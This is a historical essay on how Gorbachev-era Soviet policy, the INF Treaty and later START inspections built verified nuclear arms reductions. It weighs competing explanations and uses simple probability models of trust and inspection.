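The agreements of 1972 left the United States and the Soviet Union free to add warheads, and both kept adding them into the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. By the end of 1991 he had given up a class of missiles, begun pulling troops out of Eastern Europe, let its communist governments fall, and answered American cuts in short-range nuclear weapons with Soviet cuts, without waiting for a treaty. Historians disagree about how much of this came from a new view of the West and how much from a failing economy. They have unusually good evidence, because one of Gorbachev's advisers, Anatoly Chernyaev, kept a diary and took notes at meetings of the Politburo, the committee that ran the country. He later gave the diary and notes to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified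 records.

### What Soviet leaders feared

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton cite a party official who recalled that a few defence-industry chiefs made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from the missile factories. In response, NATO planned to station American cruise missiles and a fast new ballistic missile, the Pershing II, in Western Europe from late 1983. American specialists thought the Pershing II lacked the range and accuracy to wipe out the Soviet leadership, but Soviet leaders did not believe them, and Gorbachev later called the missile "a gun pressed to our temple".

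Soviet planners also worried about how new American weapons might work together. Two accurate missiles under development, the MX and the Trident D-5, could destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the plan for missile defence in space that President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983, could then stop the few that survived. Robert McNamara had worried in 1966 that Moscow would see American defences this way.

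Soviet leaders could fear American superiority without expecting an attack. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, as telling the East German security chief in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough of a lead to "declare checkmate" without fighting.

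The KGB nevertheless began to look for signs of a surprise attack, in a project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Its officers were to watch for full car parks at government offices, blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock, and officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls. The KGB planned to feed these observations into a computer. Miles shows that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, although many later accounts describe it as an alarm that nearly set off a war. The KGB settled its list of 292 indicators only in 1986, and East Germany's foreign intelligence chief considered the project a waste of time.

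### The dispute over Able Archer

Relations were at their worst in the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. From 7 to 11 November, NATO headquarters held its annual Able Archer exercise, in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The script ended with an all-out nuclear attack on the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies.

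Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that some people in Moscow had thought the exercise was real. The National Security Archive (2025) has published much of the evidence that supports him. The United States learned through its listening posts that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, decided not to recommend a matching alert, and came to think that recommending one could have been disastrous. In February 1984, a Soviet colonel wrote in a confidential military journal that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for a large-scale attack. In 1990, a board of intelligence advisers to the US president concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger".

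Miles answers with records from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and testimony from Soviet officers. East German commanders knew the exercise's scenario in advance and noted that its nuclear stage reflected the aims of the exercise, not NATO's view of the world. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mostly with domestic business, whereas it had held an emergency session after the airliner was shot down. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario turned nuclear, when anyone expecting a disguised attack would have been most worried.

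These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most of the evidence for alarm concerns air force units, while most of the evidence against it concerns the political leadership. Miles argues convincingly that nobody in the Politburo considered striking first. But East European archives cannot establish what the Soviet General Staff thought, and its own records remain closed. Both sides, including Miles, describe Soviet leaders as deeply worried about the balance of power.

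### Reagan's change of tone

Ten months after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", Reagan took a much milder tone towards it in a televised speech on 16 January 1984. He spoke of common interests, above all in avoiding war, and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally.

Reagan's diary suggests one reason. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended it. Documents in the National Security Archive also record him wondering whether they "are scared of us & think we are a threat" and wanting to meet them to find out. In the spiral model's terms, he had begun to consider that the Soviets might see his own side as the threat.

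Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, remembered this differently. He said in 1988 that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either deluded or bluffing, and should be ignored either way. The diary deserves more weight because Reagan wrote it at the time, but this passage does not mention Able Archer. Reagan's aims may not have changed much, since the "evil empire" speech had also called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. Soviet officials attributed the new tone to the coming election. The two governments did not agree to resume arms talks until January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took over.

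### Dating the Soviet change

Some of the rethinking in Moscow began long before Gorbachev took power. Savranskaya and Blanton describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 on a nuclear war in Europe. Official plans had Soviet troops advancing 150 km a day, but the studies found that they would advance less than 50 km a day and that most of them would die of radiation. Party doctrine required victory in any war with capitalism, so the official plans continued to assume a Soviet victory.

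Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, but this is weak evidence of what he believed, because he could resume at any time. The earliest dated evidence of a new belief is Chernyaev's diary entry for 18 January 1986, three days after Gorbachev published a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race no matter what, and had seen that this carried no risk "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally".

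The introduction to the National Security Archive's *The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev* (2007) treats this as Gorbachev's own realisation, but the diary doesn't quite prove that. Chernyaev was inferring Gorbachev's views from a public statement while still working in the party's International Department. He became Gorbachev's adviser later that year. In his memoirs he was far less impressed by the abolition plan, which he thought was mainly propaganda by the military.

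He had some grounds for that. The plan came from Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Chief of the General Staff, whose officers had a draft ready by the summer of 1985. Its first stage would have halved strategic weapons and removed all medium-range missiles from Europe. The second would have brought in Britain, France and China, and whatever weapons remained would have been destroyed by the end of the century. The Soviet Union would no longer have faced Pershing missiles and would have kept its larger army. One of the generals involved later said Akhromeyev had counted on that advantage if the Americans accepted. According to Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the officers who wrote it, and saw that it would trap the military into supporting deep cuts. Both explanations come from memoirs, written when everyone involved had reason to defend what they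 had done.

In Washington, the head of the arms control agency called the proposal "largely propaganda" (National Security Archive, 2016), but Reagan liked it. He wrote in his diary on 3 February that the United States should say it shared the goal and wanted to work out the details, and that if the plan was a publicity stunt, the Soviets would reveal it themselves. This was a low-risk way to test the offer. However, the Pentagon and most of America's allies opposed abolition, and Reagan's reply dealt only with medium-range missiles.

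At the party congress that opened in February 1986, Gorbachev said that countries should limit their forces to "reasonable sufficiency", meaning enough to defeat an attack rather than enough to match every weapon a rival had. The phrase left open how much was enough, and many generals took it to mean roughly what they already had. Under the old standard of matching, any deal that required the Soviet Union to give up more missiles than the United States was a defeat. Reasonable sufficiency gave Gorbachev grounds for accepting such deals.

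The nuclear accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 strengthened these views but cannot have created them, since the abolition plan was three months older. *Chernyaev’s Notes from the Politburo Session* records Gorbachev complaining on 3 July that neither civil defence nor the medical services were ready when the reactor exploded. One damaged reactor had overwhelmed a state that claimed to be prepared for nuclear war. Gorbachev had already compared the accident to nuclear war in a television address in May, when he also extended the halt to nuclear testing.

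### Geneva and Reykjavik

Gorbachev and Reagan first met in Geneva in November 1985. They agreed on little about weapons, but jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Gorbachev also discovered that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, which encouraged him to adopt Akhromeyev's plan two months later.

Before his second meeting with Reagan, at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev told his staff to start from American security interests, since talks would otherwise be pointless. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) includes his instructions and an American expert's briefing paper, both from 4 October. The expert predicted that Gorbachev would be coy and that Reagan would have to "smoke" him out. Gorbachev instead arrived with an offer to halve strategic weapons and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe, leaving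 British and French weapons out of the count.

The two men nearly agreed to eliminate all their nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on SDI. Gorbachev wanted research confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and offered to share the technology once it worked. He repeatedly compared SDI to keeping gas masks after a ban on poison gas. Gorbachev did not believe the offer, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines. His aide Georgy Arbatov told the Americans that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

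The notes from the following weeks do not show trust growing steadily. On the flight home Gorbachev said the meeting had made him even more of an optimist. Two days after it ended, he told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook". After the United States expelled a group of Soviet diplomats, he complained that his American "friends" had no constructive programme and were doing all they could to raise tension, according to the minutes in the Bukovsky Archive's *22 October 1986* (2016). Yet on 30 October he was ready to allow some SDI tests outside the laboratory, though not in space. He could think badly of the American government and still believe it would not attack.

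### Separating the missiles from SDI

At Reykjavik the Soviet side had insisted on a single package, with no deal on medium-range missiles unless the United States also limited SDI. Reagan called this "a major step backward" in *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Gorbachev dropped the condition in February 1987.

Gorbachev had been telling the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI" since March 1986. Soviet scientists such as Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted SDI could ever work, and advised that if it did, extra warheads and decoys would defeat it cheaply. But they had told him this before Reykjavik, where he still let SDI block a deal, so their advice does not explain why he changed his position when he did. Some accounts credit Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile. Sakharov called for a separate missile treaty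 at a Moscow conference that month.

Savranskaya and Blanton find a more ordinary reason in the files. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memorandum about American politics. Reagan had less than two years left and the Republican right was strong. Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev had to sign a smaller treaty soon if he wanted one on strategic weapons while Reagan was still president.

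The Politburo agreed the next day. The notes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* record Gorbachev fuming at "American insolence". Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for 28 years and was not regarded as a new thinker, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he admitted that this was a step backwards. On the same day, the Soviet Union conducted its first nuclear test in over eighteen months. The United States had kept testing throughout the Soviet pause.

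### The unequal treaty

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in the White House on 8 December 1987, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The gap in warheads was even wider, because each Soviet SS-20 missile carried three. Both governments accepted inspectors at their missile sites, and in spring 1987 the Soviets had proposed stricter inspections than the Americans wanted.

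The most contested concession was the Oka, a new mobile missile that NATO called the SS-23. The army was proud of it, and the treaty should not have covered it, because its designers had tested it to only 400 km. In April 1987 George Shultz, the Secretary of State, told Gorbachev that if the Oka stayed, the United States would deploy something similar in Europe. Gorbachev gave it up. He had kept Marshal Akhromeyev out of the room, then brought him in for the next topic, and the newspapers reported his presence as if he had approved. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime".

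That May, a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and other opponents. Otherwise, he might have faced more trouble from the army. The Politburo heard about the Oka only in July. The Soviet Union eventually had to destroy 239 of the missiles.

The treaty was less one-sided than it looks from these numbers. It removed the Pershing II, which could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the missiles the Soviet Union gave up could not reach the United States. Soviet strategic missiles could still destroy every target in Europe that the SS-20s had covered. Gromyko had told the Politburo before Reykjavik that deploying the SS-20 was a major error, and in military terms the treaty mostly reversed that error.

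### Which acts could change American minds

In 2000, the political scientist Andrew Kydd explained how acts like these can build trust between rivals. Suppose a state is either peaceful, wanting only security and preferring to cooperate rather than take advantage of its rival, or hostile, ready to exploit a rival that lowers its guard. Both kinds will say they are peaceful and make small concessions, because the hostile state hopes to be trusted and then gain something bigger. A concession is therefore a useful signal only if a hostile state would lose more by making it than it expects to gain from being trusted. The loss to a peaceful state must also be small enough that it will take the risk.

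To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose being trusted is worth 30 to the hostile state and 25 to the peaceful one. Either would lose 5 by pausing nuclear tests, so both would do it and the rival would learn nothing. Either would lose 100 by destroying every weapon, so neither would do it. The hostile state would lose 40 by pulling back an invasion force, but the peaceful state would lose only 15 because it had no plans to invade anyone, so only the peaceful state would pull back.

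Real signals are never so clear, and Bayes' rule shows how far one should shift a belief. Suppose American officials put the chance that the Soviet Union wants only security at 0.3, and the chance that it is hostile at 0.7. They then see it do something that a state wanting only security would do with probability 0.9, and a hostile state with probability 0.2. The chance that the Soviet Union wants only security and acts this way is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that it is hostile and acts this way is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The officials should now put the chance that it wants only security at 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66.

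| Belief beforehand | After a cheap act (0.9 of peaceful states, 0.8 of hostile ones) | After one costly act (0.9 and 0.2) | After two costly acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The last column assumes that the second act is independent evidence. A clever enemy might plan both acts together, and then the second would be weaker evidence. The second row shows an official who starts out nearly certain that the rival is hostile. This official can see the same events, reason correctly, and still think the rival is probably an enemy after one costly act.

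| Soviet act | Could a hostile Soviet Union have done it? | How Washington read it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests, August 1985 | Easily, since it could resume at any time | Propaganda |
| Abolition plan, January 1986 | Easily, since nothing would happen unless others agreed | Propaganda to most officials, though not to Reagan |
| Separating INF from SDI, February 1987 | Probably, to get rid of the Pershings | A return to the American position |
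| INF Treaty, December 1987 | Possibly, but giving up the Oka and admitting inspectors would be harder to explain | Real progress, though some conservatives thought it left Europe exposed |
| Troop cuts, December 1988 | Hardly, because they weakened its ability to attack | Welcome, but not yet proof |
| No force used in Eastern Europe, 1989 | No | The end of the Cold War, or close to it |

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and reduce its forces there by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks. He also promised to pull out assault troops and units that carried bridges for crossing rivers. An army in East Germany that meant only to defend itself would have little use for either, so withdrawing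 them came closer to meeting Kydd's test than cutting any number of missiles.

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, may have contributed to this. In Moscow in March 1987, she told Gorbachev that the size and position of Soviet forces frightened Western Europeans, who remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. He brought this up repeatedly in Politburo discussions. Gorbachev had grasped that his own army looked like a threat, much as Reagan had realized in 1983 that the United States did.

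Reagan was already convinced by May 1988. Asked in Moscow that month whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". The officials who took over under George H. W. Bush in January 1989 were more skeptical. Bush ordered a long review of policy, and Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, said publicly that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide NATO. Their doubts lasted until that autumn, when the Soviet Union let the governments of Eastern Europe fall and so gave up its main gain from the Second World War, which no hostile state would have done just to look trustworthy.

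### The exchange of 1991

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later with a similar list and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

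Neither government asked for a treaty or inspections, although these weapons were small and easy to hide. They could do without them partly because neither still expected the other to attack. But the Soviet Union was also breaking up, with thousands of short-range warheads scattered across its republics, and both governments were newly worried about these warheads and wanted them back in secure storage. The announcements reflected this worry at least as much as trust. Skipping a treaty and inspections made the cuts faster, but it also meant the United States could never confirm that Russia had finished its share.

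### Why the Cold War ended

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline was the main cause of the Soviet retreat. Soviet growth had slowed since the 1970s, the military took a far larger share of the economy than in the West, and the Soviet Union was missing out as Western companies spread production and research across many countries. On this view, retreat was the normal response of a declining power, and the new ideas mostly justified it.

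Gorbachev worried about cost. He told the Politburo on 8 October 1986 that the arms race was "overloading our economy", and that if the Americans forced another one on the country, "we will be finished", according to notes that *Der Spiegel* published and National Review quotes. But cost explains the timing poorly. Economic growth had been slowing for a decade before he took office, and Soviet military spending did not fall until about 1989. According to Reagan's directive, the build-up of Soviet strategic forces had not slackened between June 1985 and May 1986. The INF Treaty saved little, since the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles, and the Oka missile was expensive to destroy.

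Decline also left Moscow with other choices. It could have stopped developing new weapons and kept the ones it had, or cut its army quietly and held on to Eastern Europe. Chile had ordered battleships when it could not borrow the money to pay for them, because it thought Argentina would keep buying. A Soviet leader who expected an attack might also have kept buying weapons the country could not afford. Cost gave Gorbachev a reason to stop, and his new view of the West made stopping look safe. Both explanations appear in Chernyaev's diary entry, that the country had to shed the burden of the arms race and that it could do so safely.

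Robert English, in *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), traced that view to a generation of Soviet scholars and officials who had come to know the West through travel, books and work abroad from the 1950s on. Matthew Evangelista gave more credit to scientists who had argued about arms control, including missile defence, with their American counterparts for decades. Both accounts explain where the ideas came from and why Gorbachev had people like Chernyaev and Yakovlev to promote. They explain less well why the abolition plan came from the General Staff, why Gorbachev ignored good scientific advice about SDI until he had a political reason to take it, and why the ideas had been around for years without effect.

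The Soviet Union did not give in when the pressure from Reagan's military build-up was at its height, although many Americans believe that the build-up forced it to. When the Pershings arrived in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired". Gorbachev conceded most after he had stopped fearing SDI. Pressure does explain the terms of the INF Treaty quite well, however. The Soviet Union had little reason to give up its SS-20s until there were Pershings to trade them for, and the final deal went further than the "zero option" that Reagan had proposed in 1981, when hardly anyone expected Moscow to accept it. Shultz's threat over the Oka also worked.

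In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler emphasises the bond that Reagan and Gorbachev formed face to face. Their meetings did convince each man that the other sincerely wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, which briefing papers had not done. Gorbachev's harsh private remarks about Reagan after Reykjavik weaken the argument, though he was speaking to a Politburo full of sceptics and may have been protecting himself. Personal trust also did not pass easily from one president to the next, as the pause of 1989 showed. It probably did more to keep the talks going after each failure than to produce any particular concession.

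### Whether another leader would have done the same

Another Soviet leader would probably have made some of these moves. Arms talks had resumed before Gorbachev took office, the General Staff no longer believed in winning a nuclear war, and even Gromyko thought the SS-20 was a mistake and was willing to bargain it away separately. Any leader who wanted to be rid of the Pershings would therefore likely have made some kind of missile deal, though it would probably have come later and excluded the Oka.

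The acts that changed minds in Washington seem to have depended on Gorbachev himself. He forced the Oka decision on the army by keeping it from the generals. Akhromeyev, who had supported him on nuclear weapons, stepped down as Chief of the General Staff at the time of the United Nations speech. Nobody else in the leadership of 1985 is known to have favoured letting Eastern Europe go, and earlier Soviet leaders had twice sent in tanks to keep it.

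The coup of August 1991 gives some idea of the alternatives. Its leaders included Vladimir Kryuchkov, who had run foreign intelligence during the RYaN project and now headed the KGB, and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister whom Gorbachev had chosen for his loyalty after Rust's flight. Akhromeyev came back from holiday to help them, and killed himself when the coup failed.

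## On-site inspection, from 1986 to the end of New START

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on banning all nuclear tests because they could not agree on a handful of inspections a year. By 1988, American officers were checking missiles at Soviet bases with tape measures. The last treaty that gave either country the right to make such inspections expired in February 2026.

### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

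The first Soviet concession on inspection concerned troops rather than missiles. In January 1984, 35 states began talks in Stockholm on ways to make a surprise attack in Europe harder to prepare. NATO wanted advance notice of exercises and the right to inspect them, while the Soviet Union preferred general declarations. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet delegate, later recalled that Marshal Akhromeyev had attacked the idea of inspectors at a Politburo meeting, and that Gorbachev then picked him to announce the concession. Akhromeyev did so in Stockholm at the end of August 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* called this the real breakthrough.

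The delegates then argued about whose aircraft inspectors would use. The Soviet Union wanted the host country to supply the planes and pilots, but NATO feared that the host would supply a faulty plane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The delegates settled on aircraft chosen by mutual agreement and concluded the talks that September.

Under the agreement, states had to announce large exercises 42 days ahead and invite observers to any with more than 17,000 troops. A state that doubted another's compliance could send four officers to inspect. The host could not refuse, but it had to accept no more than three inspections a year. Only five took place in 1987, one of them by the United States, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the American inspection agency's official history (Harahan, 1993). Reagan welcomed the agreement but said that a treaty to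 cut weapons would need very different inspections (Reagan Library, 1986).

American scientists had got onto Soviet soil a little earlier. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers around the nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who advised Gorbachev on missile defence, arranged the project, and the first station was running by July. The ground there was quiet enough for the instruments to detect very small tremors, which weakened the old argument that small underground tests would go unnoticed.

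The monitoring stations were less impressive as a test of Soviet openness. At first they had no Soviet explosions to record because Gorbachev had halted nuclear testing, and when testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet government had them switched off during its tests. But foreigners had worked with instruments near one of the most secret places in the country, and the generals could not point to any harm.

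### The American retreat from "anywhere"

*Intermediate range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), an American summary, records that by July 1987 Soviet negotiators had accepted most of what the United States wanted for the INF Treaty, including an exchange of data, observers at the destruction of missiles, and inspections of missile sites. They were also willing to discuss inspections at undeclared sites. The United States had demanded these inspections, but the Soviet side would want the same access to private American factories and to bases in Western Europe. Intelligence agencies, defence companies and allied governments disliked the prospect, and in August the United States dropped the demand.

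The official reason was that the two governments had just agreed to ban these missiles everywhere, instead of letting each side keep 100 warheads. This reasoning had some merit, because a photograph of a single missile is evidence of a violation under a total ban, whereas under a limit the missile could be one of the permitted ones. But the ban did not make a hidden missile any easier to find. In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director conceded that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles, and that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, could do more.

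Scholars usually use Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between checking a rival and exposing oneself to explain Soviet secrecy. In this case, though, the Americans chose to be a little less certain rather than let the other side's inspectors in.

### Following the SS-20

The treaty set up a sequence of checks, each of which relied on the one before.

| Step | What happened | Record to mid-1991 |
|---|---|---|
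| Data exchange | Each government listed its missiles, launchers and sites, with dimensions and weights | Updated regularly |
| Baseline visits | Inspectors compared the lists with what they found | 114 American and 31 Soviet inspections |
| Elimination | Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed | 129 American and 64 Soviet teams |
| Closeout | Inspectors confirmed that a base had stopped all work on banned missiles | Most sites |
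| Short-notice visits | Inspectors returned to check that no missiles had come back | 60 by each side |
| Portal monitoring | Up to 30 inspectors lived outside one factory in each country | Continuous from July 1988 |

The Soviet Union declared 654 SS-20s, each with three warheads. The first American inspectors went to an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, on 1 July 1988. On a baseline visit, a team of ten landed at an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspectors had 24 hours to look around. They carried tape measures, scales, torches and a Polaroid camera. According to the same official history, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, the two countries' inspectors checked 7,681 items against the lists in two months.

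Inspectors could search only buildings and vehicles large enough to hold a banned item, so they needed to know the items' dimensions. An American team picked an SS-20 at random and measured the missile, its launcher and its canister. Later teams used these figures.

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) set out how an SS-20 had to be destroyed:

1. The owner could first remove the nuclear device and the guidance equipment.
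2. An inspector confirmed the type and number of missiles, and could look inside the canisters.
3. The owner blew up the missile in its canister or burned its stages, then crushed whatever was left of the motors.
4. The owner crushed the front section, which had held the warheads.
5. Workers cut the launching mechanism in two and sawed at least 78 cm off the back of the vehicle, so that it could not carry a missile again.
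6. Both sides signed a report.

Soviet crews also destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them. They had to leave six hours between launches and could not collect test data. Of the 654 SS-20s, 192 were gone by the end of the first treaty year and 454 by the end of the second. Crews blew up the last two at Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, on 12 May 1991, in front of 20 American inspectors.

The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles in all. This total somewhat overstates the disarmament, because both kept the nuclear material from the warheads and could use it in other weapons.

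### The missile that looked like an SS-20

The hardest problem was the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union was assembling SS-25s at Votkinsk, in the Urals, where it had built the SS-20, and moving them into some old SS-20 bases. American officials worried that an SS-25 canister might hold an SS-20.

Inspectors at the bases could tell the two missile types apart without seeing the warheads, because three warheads give off a different pattern of neutrons from one. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types from outside their canisters, and later teams compared their own readings with these. If a reading differed by more than 50%, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings showed, according to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

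American inspectors at Votkinsk watched the gates day and night and patrolled the 4.7 km perimeter. A Soviet team did the same at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made motors for the Pershing II. At Votkinsk, the United States also installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could measure a missile's second stage through the wall of a railcar.

This led to the worst dispute of the treaty's early years. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the Votkinsk plant, and Soviet officials would not let the Americans scan it, arguing that the two governments had not yet agreed on how to operate the scanner. The car sat in an American-monitored building for eight days. On 9 March the Soviet officials took it away and sent out two more cars without X-rays. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk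 working out new procedures, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month (FAS).

The Americans still had some information in the meantime, because they had measured the railcars by hand and Soviet officials had opened the first missile's canister when asked. Neither government wanted to lose the treaty over a missile that was almost certainly legal.

If an inspector saw something that did not match the documents, the hosts could explain it. If the explanation did not satisfy the inspector, the hosts took two photographs with the inspectors' camera, one for each side, and the question went to the two capitals. The governments could then raise it in the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, though most questions never got that far. Nobody could impose an answer there, so the two governments had to agree on one.

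### Counting warheads under START

START I, signed in July 1991 and in force from December 1994, covered the long-range missiles and bombers that could reach the other country. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counting each type of missile as carrying a fixed number, whatever was actually on it. Inspectors could pick a missile, have the front uncovered and check that it held no more warheads than that number. The two sides also exchanged data from missile tests. Monitors stayed at Votkinsk, though DTRA, the Pentagon agency that later ran the inspections, notes that START did not allow X-ray imaging there.

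The warheads stayed under covers, which hid their design but could make them hard to count. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russian covers had sometimes prevented American inspectors from confirming the number, but the inspections continued.

New START replaced the treaty in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and counted the warheads actually on each missile. It allowed 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, they received a list of how many warheads each missile carried. They chose one missile, the hosts opened its front section, and the inspectors counted the objects inside, which were under covers. They could use a neutron detector on anything the hosts said was not nuclear.

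Checking even ten missiles a year can reveal cheating. If a share *f* of the missiles carry more warheads than declared, and inspectors count the warheads on *n* missiles chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Chance of catching one in a year (10 counts) | In three years (30 counts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
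| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% |

If a country cheated on 1% of a force of 500 missiles, inspectors would probably miss those five missiles, but a few extra warheads would hardly change the balance between two countries with 1,550 each. Cheating enough to matter would be very risky. Inspections deter cheating only if the cheater can't hide the evidence first, so the hosts had to stop moving missiles soon after the inspectors named a base. Inspections also covered only declared missiles, so satellites were still needed to find any others.

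New START dropped the permanent monitors at Votkinsk, who had left in December 2009, and relied instead on advance notice of each missile that left the factory. The treaty's commission never resolved a dispute over submarine launch tubes that the United States had disabled and B-52 bombers it had converted so that they no longer counted toward the limits. Russia said it could not confirm that these changes were permanent. Russia had a point, since a former American arms control envoy later urged the Senate to start reversing both (Billingslea, *Arms Race 2.0*, 2025). He thought the work on the submarines would take two to three years, so the conversions had at least made a breakout slow.

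### The convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no provision for on-site inspection. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and no foreign inspector had a right to go and see. Some Western scientists found the story plausible. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth only in 1992.

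Other governments learned the scale of the secret germ programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in October 1989. At that time the Soviet Union was destroying its SS-20s in front of American inspectors. It probably kept one agreement and broke the other partly because cheating on missiles was more likely to be caught, though a germ programme was also much cheaper to keep and easier to deny. The same leaders were in charge of both, so a change of mind about the West cannot explain the difference.

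Inspectors might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme. When British and American experts visited Soviet laboratories in January 1991, they saw equipment that looked suited to testing weapons, but they could not disprove their hosts' innocent explanations. A missile such as the SS-20 was easier to verify because inspectors could identify it by its length and diameter. Talks on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspections would fail to catch cheating while exposing its biodefence work and its drug companies' secrets.

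### How inspection ended

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the ban by testing a new missile. The Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not settle the dispute (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

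New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after the two sides had carried out 328. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and visa rules made it harder for its own inspectors to travel. On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help, and that the West now wanted to inspect those bases.

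The complaint was self-serving, because Russia had started the war. But it was a real example of the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, since what an inspector sees at a base could help someone attack it. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States stopped sending most of its treaty data that June, so each country again watched the other mainly from outside.

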